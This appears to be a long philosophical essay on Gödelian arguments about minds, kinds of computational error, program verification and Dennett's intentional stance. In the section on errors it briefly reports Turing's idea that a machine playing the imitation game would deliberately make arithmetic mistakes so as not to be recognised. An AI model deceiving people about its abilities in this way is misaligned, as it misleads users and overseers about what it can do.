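Stockfish can consult endgame tables, but with twenty pieces on the board it still has to search and score positions without a guarantee of finding the best move. The same program can therefore be a heuristic for perfect play in the middlegame and an algorithm for it once enough pieces have been captured. Dennett's second premise is now false for these small endings but still true for the game as a whole. His objection still holds, because a program that won rook endings by search before it had a table also won them because of its procedure, and the table added a guarantee of finding the best move.

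### Does logic constrain machines or descriptions?

Dennett had already attacked Lucas's argument in his essay "The Abilities of Men and Machines". McCarthy's comments quote its opening claim that logic constrains what people should count as "defensible descriptions or interpretations of things", rather than constraining things in the world directly. On this view, nobody can use Gödel's theorem to predict what a machine will do until somebody has decided which of its outputs count as assertions and what those assertions mean.

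The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, supports the idea with an imagined program that takes any sentence P and prints "P and not-P". Its outputs are contradictions, but a formal description of how the computer moves from state to state is consistent, because it never puts the computer in two states at once. Similarly, even if a brain follows consistent physical rules, its owner's beliefs may be inconsistent, because the rules concern the brain's states while the beliefs may concern something else, such as arithmetic.

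In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his paper of the same name, Lucas (2003) replies to critics who accuse him of confusing levels. He points out that a compiler translates a programming language into machine code deterministically, and that any sequence of operations specified in one can be specified in the other. He therefore thinks it fair to describe the machine in the higher-level language and apply Gödel's theorem there. He is right about programming languages, but the relevant levels are the machine's steps and its assertions, and no compiler translates a list of steps into a list of assertions. McDermott's program would print the same contradictions whatever language it was written in.

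Lucas makes a stronger point in the same paper. A machine that represented a mathematician would have to be able to answer questions in arithmetic, so someone could reasonably treat its answers as assertions. Gödel's theorem would then limit those assertions if they were consistent, which is the same condition that caused problems in 1961.

McCarthy agreed that Lucas's argument fails but rejected Dennett's claim about logic. He thought that logic constrains what machines can do as well as how people can describe them. He imagined a physical object that could quickly answer any question about whether a given program will halt. Its owner could use it to break any cipher with a key shorter than the message. She would ask whether there is a possible message, made up almost entirely of English words, whose first bit is zero, and then ask about the next bit. She could read other people's mail this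 way without finding any deep meaning in the object's behaviour.

McCarthy wasn't sure that Dennett would accept this as a counterexample, and Dennett could say that "yes" and "no" are still interpretations of the object's signals. But once the owner has decided that a green light means yes and a red light means no, Turing's theorem constrains what machines can do, because it implies that no computer program can turn on the correct light for every question.

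McCarthy also noticed that a Gödel formula belongs to a theory of arithmetic, not to a machine as such. A single computer can print the theorems of any theory its user describes to it. Examining its circuits may not settle which theory, if any, the machine holds to be true. Dennett seems right about this question but wrong to make it a general rule about logic. Once people have chosen the task and how to encode the answers, logic limits how well any program can do.

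### Methods that mathematicians know to be sound

Penrose returned to the subject in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He rejects the suggestion that mathematicians use a fallible procedure, arguing that they can know their methods to be *sound*, meaning that everything those methods establish is true. The argument is easiest to follow in a version about halting, which McDermott sets out.

Suppose that every possible program has a number, and that a program A contains all the methods by which mathematicians show that a computation never stops. Given a program number q and an input n, A stops only when it has derived that program q runs forever on input n. Another program, with number k, receives a number n and runs A on the pair (n, n). Running program k on input k is therefore the same as running A on the pair (k, k). If this computation stopped, A would have derived that it never stops, which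 would be false. So if A is sound, the computation runs forever. Anyone who knows that A is sound can work this out, but A never outputs this result because it never stops on (k, k).

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true. McDermott accepts this conclusion and finds it harmless, because he thinks no sensible person would suppose that mathematicians embody a sound algorithm. Mathematicians make mistakes. For example, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map contained an error, and the correction did not appear until 1890.

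Penrose tries to set such cases aside as correctable slips. He is interested in what mathematicians consider "unassailably" true, and in the book he imagines a robot that marks such conclusions with a star. McDermott asks what the star corresponds to in real life. Publication in a good journal isn't enough, because some published errors have survived for more than a century. Gödel's theorem rules out equating the star with provability in a particular formal system. McDermott complains that Penrose wants unassailability to be "both informal and guaranteed accurate", and cannot see how that is possible.

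Penrose (1996) replied that this was his point. He argued that mathematicians have an informal standard of proof that no computation can capture, and that they can normally tell, given enough time, whether an argument meets it. He asked how they could have access to such a standard if they were merely computational.

The halting guesser suggests an answer, because it can use computation to get closer and closer to a standard that no algorithm can meet. Raising its limit from a million steps to a billion corrects some of its mistakes. As the limit keeps rising, the guesser eventually settles on the right answer for any given program, although no one can say in general when that has happened. Penrose would have to show that mathematicians do something that this kind of improvement can't account for.

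David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, concedes more to Penrose, granting that human mathematical competence may be sound apart from slips. But he sees no reason why people should be able to tell that the corresponding formal system F is sound. Penrose assumes that F consists of axioms and rules of inference that mathematicians could inspect one by one. F might instead be a simulation of a whole brain that processes a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a system into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the brain. So people could be a sound system without being able to see that it is sound, and Gödel's theorem would not make this surprising.

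Chalmers thought a second argument in *Shadows* was much better. A mathematician supposes that her powers of reasoning are exactly those of F. She trusts her own reasoning, so if she is F, F is sound. Then F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F", is also sound, so its Gödel formula is true. F′ cannot prove this formula, but she has just derived it from the statement that F′ adds to F. She therefore concludes that she is not F, whatever F may be.

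Chalmers attributes the problem to her certainty that her own reasoning is sound. Suppose that she notices what she believes, can draw simple inferences and is certain that she never believes a contradiction. Gödel's technique supplies a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". If she believed S, she would believe that she didn't believe it, and since she notices her beliefs, she would also believe that she did, which is a contradiction. She is certain that she believes no contradictions, so she concludes that she doesn't believe S. That conclusion is equivalent to S, so she now believes S and has contradicted herself. This reasoning doesn't assume that she is a machine. Chalmers infers that people may be sound but cannot know unassailably that they are.

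Penrose answered that a system can safely trust itself if it makes only a limited kind of assertion. He restricted his argument to statements that a particular computation never stops, and S is not one of them. His example is an imaginary system that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. This system can reflect on its own perfect record without contradiction because it never has to assert what it concludes.

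The example shows that self-trust need not be contradictory, but it is less clear whether this rescues the argument about F. The mathematician in that argument reaches her conclusion about a computation by thinking about her own soundness, so she has to trust those thoughts as well as the statements she announces. Penrose's imaginary system is correct by stipulation and doesn't need to reason to any conclusion.

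### What the chess reply leaves unproved

Dennett's reply shows that the inference is invalid, but not that minds are algorithmic, since an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. We know that an algorithm is responsible for a chess program's success because programmers wrote it, but no one has comparable knowledge of a mathematician's brain. Dennett allowed that Penrose might be right about physics, and claimed only that Penrose had not shown the need for a revolution in it.

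He made a bolder claim about chess players. In a passage that appears in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), he rejects the idea that the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by methods entirely unlike Kasparov's. Kasparov's brain, he writes, is "so far as we know, a massively parallel search engine" with outstanding ways of avoiding unpromising lines. This claim about how a brain works may well be true, but the checkmate argument provides no evidence for it, because an equally strong player might have chosen his moves in a quite different way.

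By 1996 Penrose was relying on plausibility as well as logic. He accepted as "logical possibilities" that people might reason by an algorithm they could never understand, or by an unsound one, but he found both implausible, partly because of evolution. Mathematicians can use Gödel's method to go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and he argued that nothing in the lives of our remote ancestors would have selected for an algorithm that could do that. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general, non-computational quality of understanding.

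Dennett's by-product theory is the obvious alternative. An algorithm that was good at weighing evidence and arguments for everyday purposes might also be good at set theory, just as hands that evolved for other reasons can play the piano. Neither man had much evidence about how the ability arose. The philosopher Aaron Sloman (1992), in *The emperor's real mind*, also considered Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem unjustified, but he thought it was a mistake to look to the concept of an algorithm to explain mental abilities. He thought the architecture of an intelligent system matters more, because what makes something intelligent is how it does things.

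## What counts as an error

In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. In a sample exchange from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds the reply is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

Turing doesn't comment on the wrong digit, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. So 105621 is a mistake in addition but may be a good move in the game. If a machine printed the same number because its adding circuit was damaged, that would be a different kind of mistake.

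### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing thought that people who claimed machines cannot make mistakes were confusing two kinds of mistake. In an *error of functioning*, a mechanical or electrical fault stops the machine from behaving as designed. Philosophers usually ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", which are mathematical fictions and by definition never break down, so in this sense the claim is true.

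An *error of conclusion* occurs when a machine prints something false, which can only happen once somebody has given its output a meaning. A machine that types "0 = 1" over and over may be working exactly as its designer planned. A more useful machine might draw general conclusions from particular cases, and Turing says we must expect such a method to go wrong occasionally. He remarks elsewhere that most English children decide that everybody speaks English. A machine that generalised from data collected in England could print the same falsehood without any fault in its circuits.

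A hardware fault and a false output can each occur without the other, and a fault can even turn a false output into a true one. In the standard code for text, the characters 0 and 1 differ by a single bit. If a faulty circuit flips that bit in the 1, a machine that was supposed to type "0 = 1" types "0 = 0", which is true.

Douglas Hofstadter made a similar point about brains in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He saw no reason why faultless hardware could not support confusion or forgetting at a higher level. People can believe false things or add up a restaurant bill incorrectly even when each of their neurons is working properly, firing when its incoming signals add up to more than a threshold.

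To call something an error, we need a standard that it could fail to meet. Hofstadter says that even a dying neuron functions correctly, in the sense that its components still obey the laws of physics. Nothing could be an error by that standard, because everything obeys the laws of physics, even a broken computer. But the dying neuron fails a different standard, because it has stopped doing what neurons do for the animal.

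### One program with four possible faults

Software usually has several such standards. People decide what they need, write a specification, design an algorithm to meet it, write code that carries out the algorithm, and run the code on hardware. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, go through these stages with a small program that computes factorials. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, which is also the number of orders in which four people can sit along a bench. The program uses two rules:

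factorial(0) = 1

factorial(n) = n × factorial(n − 1) for any other n

Suppose a hostess uses the program to count the possible seating plans for four guests. A fault could occur at any stage.

| Fault in | What goes wrong | Answer for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | In binary, 24 is 11000. A faulty memory cell changes the second 1 to a 0. | 16 |
| Code | The programmer types 0 instead of 1 in the first rule, so every product includes a zero. | 0 |
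| Design | The algorithm adds where it should multiply, giving 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1. | 11 |
| Specification | The guests will sit at a round table, and the hostess only cares who is on each person's left and right. She needs 6, but she asked for the factorial of the number of guests. | 24 |

The answer 16 isn't even what the code should produce. The answer 0 is what the code should produce, but it doesn't follow the algorithm. The answer 11 follows the code and the algorithm but doesn't meet the specification. The answer 24 meets the specification but is no use to the hostess. Each fault needs a different repair, and new memory would fix only the first.

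Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify errors by the level at which they arise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their scheme, hardware faults are *operational malfunctions*. *Mistakes* are inconsistencies, such as requiring exact factorials of all numbers but allowing at most ten digits for each result. *Failures* occur when one level doesn't do what the level above requires, as when the algorithm adds instead of multiplying. *Slips* are errors in the code, such as syntax errors or using a variable before giving it a value.

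The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini sorts miscomputations by what people compare the machine with. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst 2020) lists Piccinini's five cases. A machine can go wrong relative to its designer's intentions, its blueprint or what the manufacturer built, or because of bad programming or bad use. The table omits bad use, which would occur if the hostess typed 40 instead of 4.

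It isn't always clear which stage is to blame. If someone enters −1, the program has to calculate −1 × factorial(−2), which requires factorial(−3), and so on. It never reaches 0, and it normally continues until it runs out of memory for its unfinished calculations. Floridi and colleagues give the specification as "To obtain the factorial of an integer", but −1 is an integer that has no factorial. The fault therefore seems to be in the specification, which should have excluded negative numbers. A programmer could also reasonably blame the design for not rejecting them.

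Software goes wrong differently from most other products. One screwdriver can break while others of the same model are fine. Floridi and colleagues call this *dysfunction* and argue that software cannot dysfunction. If the algorithm adds instead of multiplying, every copy of the program gives the same wrong answer on every working machine. They allow that a program can *misfunction* to a limited extent, which means it does its job but has unwanted side effects.

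A second computer can take over when the first has a faulty memory cell, but if both run the same bad code, both will print the same wrong answer. Brian Cantwell Smith makes this point in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) about "fault-tolerant" computers, which cope well with hardware failures but do nothing to improve the software they run.

### Whether machines miscompute

Dewhurst argues that none of these errors is really a miscomputation. Whether the specification, design, code or use is bad, the fault lies with a person, and the machine has computed exactly what that person gave it.

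Hardware faults are harder for him to dismiss. He considers a circuit that receives two voltages and produces an output if their sum is above a threshold. Suppose each input is 0 or 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the circuit responds only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If age lowers the threshold to 0.5, it responds when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR.

Dewhurst says that the old circuit computes OR perfectly well, though most people would say that it computes AND badly. He agrees that the component has malfunctioned, because its physical structure has changed. But he identifies the rule a circuit follows with the rule its present structure embodies. His reason is that a circuit's structure determines how it responds to voltages, and the circuit doesn't understand rules or choose to obey them.

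This means that, by definition, a circuit can't follow its rule incorrectly, just as every procedure that always halts is trivially an algorithm for some task. Dewhurst doesn't want to ban the word "miscomputation", but he worries that it lumps together problems with little in common, such as programming errors and manufacturing defects, which need quite different solutions. That is a good reason to specify the fault, but not to deny that the circuit got the answer wrong.

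Dewhurst also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Chris Tucker, who distinguishes a mechanism's *proper function*, what it is supposed to do, from its *actual function*, what its physical structure makes it do. For Tucker, a miscomputation is a mismatch between the two. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, but would reserve the word "computation" for the actual function, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology. An engineer needs to know the actual function to predict what the old circuit will do next, and the proper function to know that it needs replacing.

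### Kripke on broken machines

If a machine has a proper function, something must determine what that function is. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that the machine's physical behaviour cannot determine it.

Kripke was mainly asking what makes it true that a person means one thing by a word and not another. He invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. All her past sums fit both operations, so a sceptic can ask why we should think she has always meant "plus". One possible answer is that she could build a machine that embodies the function she means, enter 68 and 57, and settle the question by seeing whether it prints 125 or 5.

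Kripke gave two reasons why a machine's behavior doesn't settle which function it computes. A real machine can only handle numbers up to a certain size, so infinitely many functions agree with everything it will ever print. It can also break down, because wires melt and gears slip. If it prints 5 when given 68 and 57, it may be adding badly, or it may be correctly computing "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. To decide, we would have to know which outputs are malfunctions, and that depends on what the designer intended. Kripke pointed out that a designer might even have planned for the wires to melt, in which case a machine that looked broken to everybody else would be working as she intended.

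The factorial program is a more ordinary example. Many computers store its result as a signed 32-bit integer, which can be at most 2,147,483,647. The factorial of 13 is 6,227,020,800, so a typical machine keeps only the last 32 bits and prints 1,932,053,504. Someone counting the ways to seat thirteen guests along a bench would get a wrong answer that looks plausible. But programmers who write random-number generators often rely on this truncation, and one of them might want exactly this result. An engineer who measured the circuits would find no difference between the two cases.

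The natural reply is that a machine's function depends on the people who design or use it, as Kripke himself said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the intentional theory of function and contrasts it with a causal theory, on which a thing's function depends on its physical capacities. The causal theory has trouble with malfunctions, because whatever a broken device does would be its new function. It also has trouble with side effects, such as the heat a phone gives off during a long call, which nobody designed it to produce. Turner suggests combining the two theories, since an artefact needs both people who want it to do something and a structure that can do it.

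Even when a circuit is in perfect condition, the function it computes can depend on how someone interprets its voltages. Suppose its output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the circuit computes AND. If low voltage stands for "true", the same circuit computes OR, because its output is true whenever at least one input is true.

One difficulty with this reply is that people's intentions may differ. Smith imagines a country whose people want peace. The president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. After several more steps, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. If a correct program is one that does what was intended, we still need to know whose intention counts, because the program could satisfy the technician's instructions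 and do nothing for peace.

Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it true that the designer intended "plus" and not "quus". We can use the designer's intentions to decide what counts as a machine's error only if we take people's intentions for granted. Engineers can reasonably do so, but a philosopher who hopes to explain what people mean by comparing them with machines cannot, because on this view a machine's function depends on what people mean.

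Brains have no designer who can tell us what counts as an error. Dewhurst borrows the philosopher Justin Garson's example of a child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home and is later diagnosed with conduct disorder. Garson suggests that many mental disorders are similar mismatches between a system that works well and its environment, and Dewhurst compares them to design errors. The comparison is helpful as long as "design" doesn't imply that someone chose the behaviour. The child's aggression may have been useful at home and harmful at school, even if the same brain processes produced it in both places.

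### What a proof of correctness shows

Once people have agreed on a specification, they can sometimes prove that a program meets it. The factorial program is short enough for a proof in a few lines. When the input is 0, the program returns 1, which is the factorial of 0. For any positive whole number n, the program multiplies its answer for n − 1 by n, so if it is right for n − 1, it is also right for n. Since it is right for 0, it is right for 1, then for 2, and so on for every positive whole number.

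Longer programs need more elaborate methods, two of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In *theorem proving*, the verifier represents the program as a set of axioms and derives the specification from them. In *model checking*, the verifier represents the program as a set of states with possible transitions between them, and a computer searches these for a violation of the specification. Both methods can cover cases that nobody has tried, whereas testing covers only the inputs that the testers choose. Testing can therefore show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put it.

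The specification may still be wrong. Smith imagines a program that receives a number C and must produce two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Somebody proves that the program meets this specification and then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof was valid, but the specification did not exclude 1. If the programmer excludes 1, the program might return −1 and −14. If they then exclude −1 as well, no whole numbers satisfy the specification for 13 or any other prime, so no program could meet it for every input.

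Smith concluded that a proof of correctness shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, are consistent with each other. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". When a proof attempt fails, the specification may need changing rather than the program, since specifications can be as complicated and full of bugs as programs. He still thought such proofs worthwhile, because trying to write one forces people to make their assumptions explicit and often uncovers bugs.

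A complete specification is hard to write even for something familiar. Smith tries to specify a refrigerator for an outside supplier. He lists its temperature, volume, power consumption and cost, then notices that he hasn't required it to be quiet, or not to fling projectiles at whoever opens the door. Adding requirements can also rule out good refrigerators. For example, a customer might put a working toaster inside one and complain that it no longer meets the temperature specification. People who sign contracts rely on common sense in such cases, but a formal proof uses only what the specification contains.

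The program and its specification may also rest on the same false assumptions about the world. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat thought an attack was unlikely, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, so they didn't strike back.

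Nobody had proved the Thule system correct, but Smith sees no reason to think a proof would have exposed the problem. The designers had not thought of the moon when they modelled what the radar might detect. They would have written the specification in terms of the same model, so a program that met it could still have mistaken the moon for missiles. Traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal have a less dangerous version of the problem, because a bicycle may not contain enough metal to trigger the detector.

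### Fetzer's attack and the replies

The proof for the factorial program also assumes that the machine multiplies correctly. Multiplication in mathematics has no size limit, but on a 32-bit machine the program gives the wrong result for 13. The proof is still valid, but it applies to an abstract machine with properties that the real one lacks.

The philosopher James Fetzer generalised this objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, because algorithms are logical structures. But a program running on a computer is a physical process, and Fetzer argued that we can only learn from experience how a physical process will behave. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance. Turing had already noticed that physical machines differ from their logical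 descriptions, but he did not draw this conclusion. He wrote that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps from one definite state to another. A light switch passes through positions between on and off, but for most purposes we can ignore them.

Fetzer's paper angered many verification researchers. Some replied in letters to the journal that nobody who understood the field had promised the guarantee he was attacking. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but Fetzer had a point about the language, because a customer who hears that a program is "provably correct" could easily expect it to work.

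A better reply is that every branch of engineering has the same limitation. Engineers use a model of steel to calculate whether a bridge will bear a load. A flaw in a particular beam can make the result wrong, so they also inspect the beams. Likewise, a proof can rule out errors in the code for all inputs, and tests can check whether the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the most successful approaches combine proof and testing. Fetzer's argument rules out certainty about physical machines, but it doesn't show that proofs can't make them more reliable.

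A different objection came from the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis in 1979. Mathematicians read each other's proofs and can usually see why the conclusion follows, but proofs about programs are typically so long and tedious that people leave them to a computer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the user then has to trust the program that carries out the proof, which may also contain bugs. Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord replied in 2007 that a separate program can check the finished proof. A checker can be quite small, which makes it easier to verify than the program that found the proof. The user then has to take less on trust, but still has to trust something.

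### A test of a verified compiler

Compilers provide some evidence about how much proofs help. A compiler bug can turn a correct program into one that gives wrong answers, and the programmer may then search the original code for a mistake that isn't there. CompCert is a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. Most of it has a computer-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. At the time of the tests described below, the proof did not cover the early stages that read the C program and put it into a simpler form.

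Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers using their tool Csmith, which wrote random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made an error. They didn't need to know the right answer in advance, though this method would miss an error that all the compilers shared. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler tested produced wrong code at some point.

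Six bugs of this kind were found in CompCert's unverified early stages. One affected a check of whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the translated program evaluated it as false because CompCert had treated −1 as a very large positive number.

Another problem was in the proof's model of the hardware. One PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, and the model left out this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing −44432, which doesn't fit. The assembler, which turns these instructions into binary code, rejected them. The proof was valid for the processor as modeled, without the 16-bit limit.

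CompCert's developers extended the proof to cover more of the early stages, partly in response to these reports. The researchers then used about six years of processor time looking for wrong code in the new version and found none. They also found none of the optimising-stage bugs that they had found in every other compiler. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented errors, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because CompCert also differed from the other compilers in other ways. For example, it attempted fewer optimisations, which left less room for mistakes.

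The result also depends on the range of programs that Csmith could generate. Smith observes that people usually accept software because it has worked well for a substantial time in the situations where they want to use it, and he regards a proof as added insurance at best. Compilers get plenty of such use, but a missile-defence system of the sort the United States was planning in 1985 could not be fully tested without a nuclear attack. Its builders could run simulations, but these also rely on a model, and the Thule designers would probably have left the moon out of a simulated sky too.

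## Predicting from physics, from design and from goals

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do next. A repairman can reason from the machine's physical condition (the *physical stance*), a programmer from its design (the *design stance*), and an opponent from what a good player would do in its place (the *intentional stance*). Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, as a belief may be about the weather.

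### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what a machine is made of, what state it is in and what is acting on it, then uses the laws of nature to calculate what happens next. In principle this works for anything, given the right laws and measurements. But a chess computer has far too many parts to measure, and Dennett calls tracing the electricity from the opponent's move to the printed reply "a pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns with one obvious cause, such as when a computer won't answer because it is unplugged or flooded.

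The design stance requires a description of the parts and what each one does, which for a computer includes the program. The observer assumes that every part does its job, then works out what will happen step by step. This takes much less work than predicting from physics, because the observer can ignore what the parts are made of. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or in conditions it wasn't designed for, such as being filled with liquid helium.

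A design-stance prediction also depends on which description of the design the observer has. Someone who has read only the specification of the mistyped factorial program will expect it to return 24 for four guests, while someone who has read the code will correctly expect 0.

According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design. An opponent's best hope of predicting a move was to work out the most reasonable one, given the computer's goals, the rules of chess and the information it had. This takes much less calculation than following the program. But it assumes that the machine isn't broken and that its design is good enough to find the reasonable move. The prediction can also fail because several moves are equally good, or because the opponent is too weak a player to see which is best.

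Suppose the computer's queen can take a rook that a pawn is guarding. With Shannon's values, the computer gains 5 points for taking the rook and loses 9 if the pawn then takes the queen. Suppose also that a quiet move would leave the score unchanged.

| Machine | Its score for taking the rook | Prediction from goals | Prediction from the program | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the reply | 5 − 9 = −4 | leaves the rook | leaves the rook | leaves the rook |
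| Ignores the reply | 5 | leaves the rook | takes the rook | takes the rook |
| Considers the reply, but a faulty memory cell has changed the queen's value to 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | leaves the rook | leaves the rook | takes the rook |

A complete physical prediction would always be right, if anyone could carry it out. In practice, a repairman who found the bad memory cell would go back to the program and trace through it using the wrong value for the queen.

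In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that when the stances disagree, a physical prediction overrides a design prediction, and a design prediction overrides an intentional one. The extra accuracy usually requires an impractical amount of calculation, and a prediction based on one machine's circuits is hard to transfer to another machine.

### Working out what an agent will do

*True Believers* describes how to use the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. As a rule, the observer should assume that the agent believes every truth that matters to it and that its experience has made available. A guest at a party will normally know where the food is, but not the ratio of people in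 spectacles to people in trousers. False beliefs require a special explanation. For example, a man may believe there is a snake on the barstool because he seems to see one.

People often predict behavior from goals, and psychologists have tested when people do this with machines. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, almost anyone can predict where it will go without studying mice. Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, allowing for a few who mishear or refuse to cooperate. This prediction requires no knowledge of how mathematicians multiply.

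The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to predict behaviour from links between stimuli and bodily movements, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to get food by taking exactly four steps and pressing a bar with its nose. If we move the bar an inch further away, a mouse that has learned only a series of movements should poke its nose into empty air. Anyone who thinks the mouse is trying to get food expects it to take a fifth step.

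A Skinnerian could reply that the mouse has learned to produce a result, the bar going down, rather than a series of movements. Dennett answers with the example of a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. An optical illusion that makes the shorter picture look longer would probably lead him to press the wrong button, because his choice depends on which picture he believes is longer. If he had simply learned to pick the longer one, the illusion would not affect him.

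It can seem too easy to attribute a goal to something. In *True Believers*, Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett answers that the lectern's supposed goal gives no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay where it was and chose the belief and the desire to fit. Pushing the lectern into the corridor would also test the goal. If it wanted to be back in the lecture room and could act on that desire, it would return. We could add that it wants to return but cannot move, but then the goal adds nothing to what we already knew from physics. By contrast, someone who knows only that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees can predict that it will run the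 boiler for longer if a window is open in winter. Researchers have tried to turn comparisons of this kind into statistical tests for goals.

An engineer who understands the thermostat could make the same prediction without mentioning a goal. Dennett accepts this, but he argues that although people can choose whether to take the intentional stance towards something, how well their predictions would turn out if they did is an objective fact.

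### Agents that make mistakes

The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that people are not ideally rational. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Stich imagines an astronaut who can see an asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls, which sends his craft into a spin. Forgetting is an ordinary explanation for such a mistake, but it makes no sense if the astronaut is ideally rational.

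In Stich's example, a safety engineer named Oscar has data that logically entail an equation any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger. Oscar fails to halt the operation, and the factory explodes. Six months later, a professor proves the theorem needed to derive the equation from the data. An ideal agent would have known about the danger, but nobody could reasonably blame Oscar for missing it.

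In Dennett's early account, when a prediction about someone fails, people first look for missing information or unexpected goals. They think the person must not have heard, or must not know English. If the predictions keep failing, they stop assuming the person is rational and fall back on the design stance, as an asylum attendant may do with a patient who always does the opposite of what anyone suggests. Stich thinks this is wrong about everyday mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, he assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that the boy is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

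Stich is right about the boy, but "he isn't very good at sums" lets us predict only that he will sometimes give the wrong change. Predicting the amount requires knowing how he subtracts. Suppose a customer pays 80 cents for a 45-cent lemonade. If the boy always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, he will get 5 for the units and 4 for the tens and hand over 45 cents instead of 35. The customer could predict this mistake from the boy's procedure, but not from his wish to give the right change.

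In *True Believers*, Dennett says that an observer should start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as the evidence requires. The revision can be limited to some of a person's behaviour. In an example from Stich, Smith knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar anyway and eats it. A friend who expected him to resist would be wrong, but she could still correctly predict that he would go to the checkout, pay and unwrap the chocolate before eating it, because he is rational enough to do these things.

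Dennett expects creatures to be rational because, he argues, natural selection has produced ones that mostly believe the truth about the things that matter to them. Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless. This is a good objection to the claim about true beliefs, but a weaker one to predicting behaviour by assuming rationality. An animal that only suspected the food was poisonous, and had plenty else to eat, would also be rational to avoid it. An observer who knows what the animal has eaten can therefore predict what it will avoid without deciding whether it believes the food is poisonous or only suspects it.

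### Knowing the result but not the moves

Even when the intentional stance works, it seldom predicts the exact move in a chess game. Dennett estimates that it usually rules out about ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave about three of thirty possible replies. It is more reliable for less detailed predictions. A well-informed listener may be confident that a politician will side with the unions against her party, even though nobody can foresee the exact words of her speech.

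Dennett imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle. They listen as Mrs. Gardner answers a call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The Earthling can make his prediction without knowing about the junction, because he can expect a driver who wants to get home to avoid collisions.

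The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a similar case in *Belief in Intelligence*, in which Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he can only look for the best move himself, so he would predict the same move from either man. He concludes that when he calls Kasparov the more intelligent player, he is predicting that Kasparov will win.

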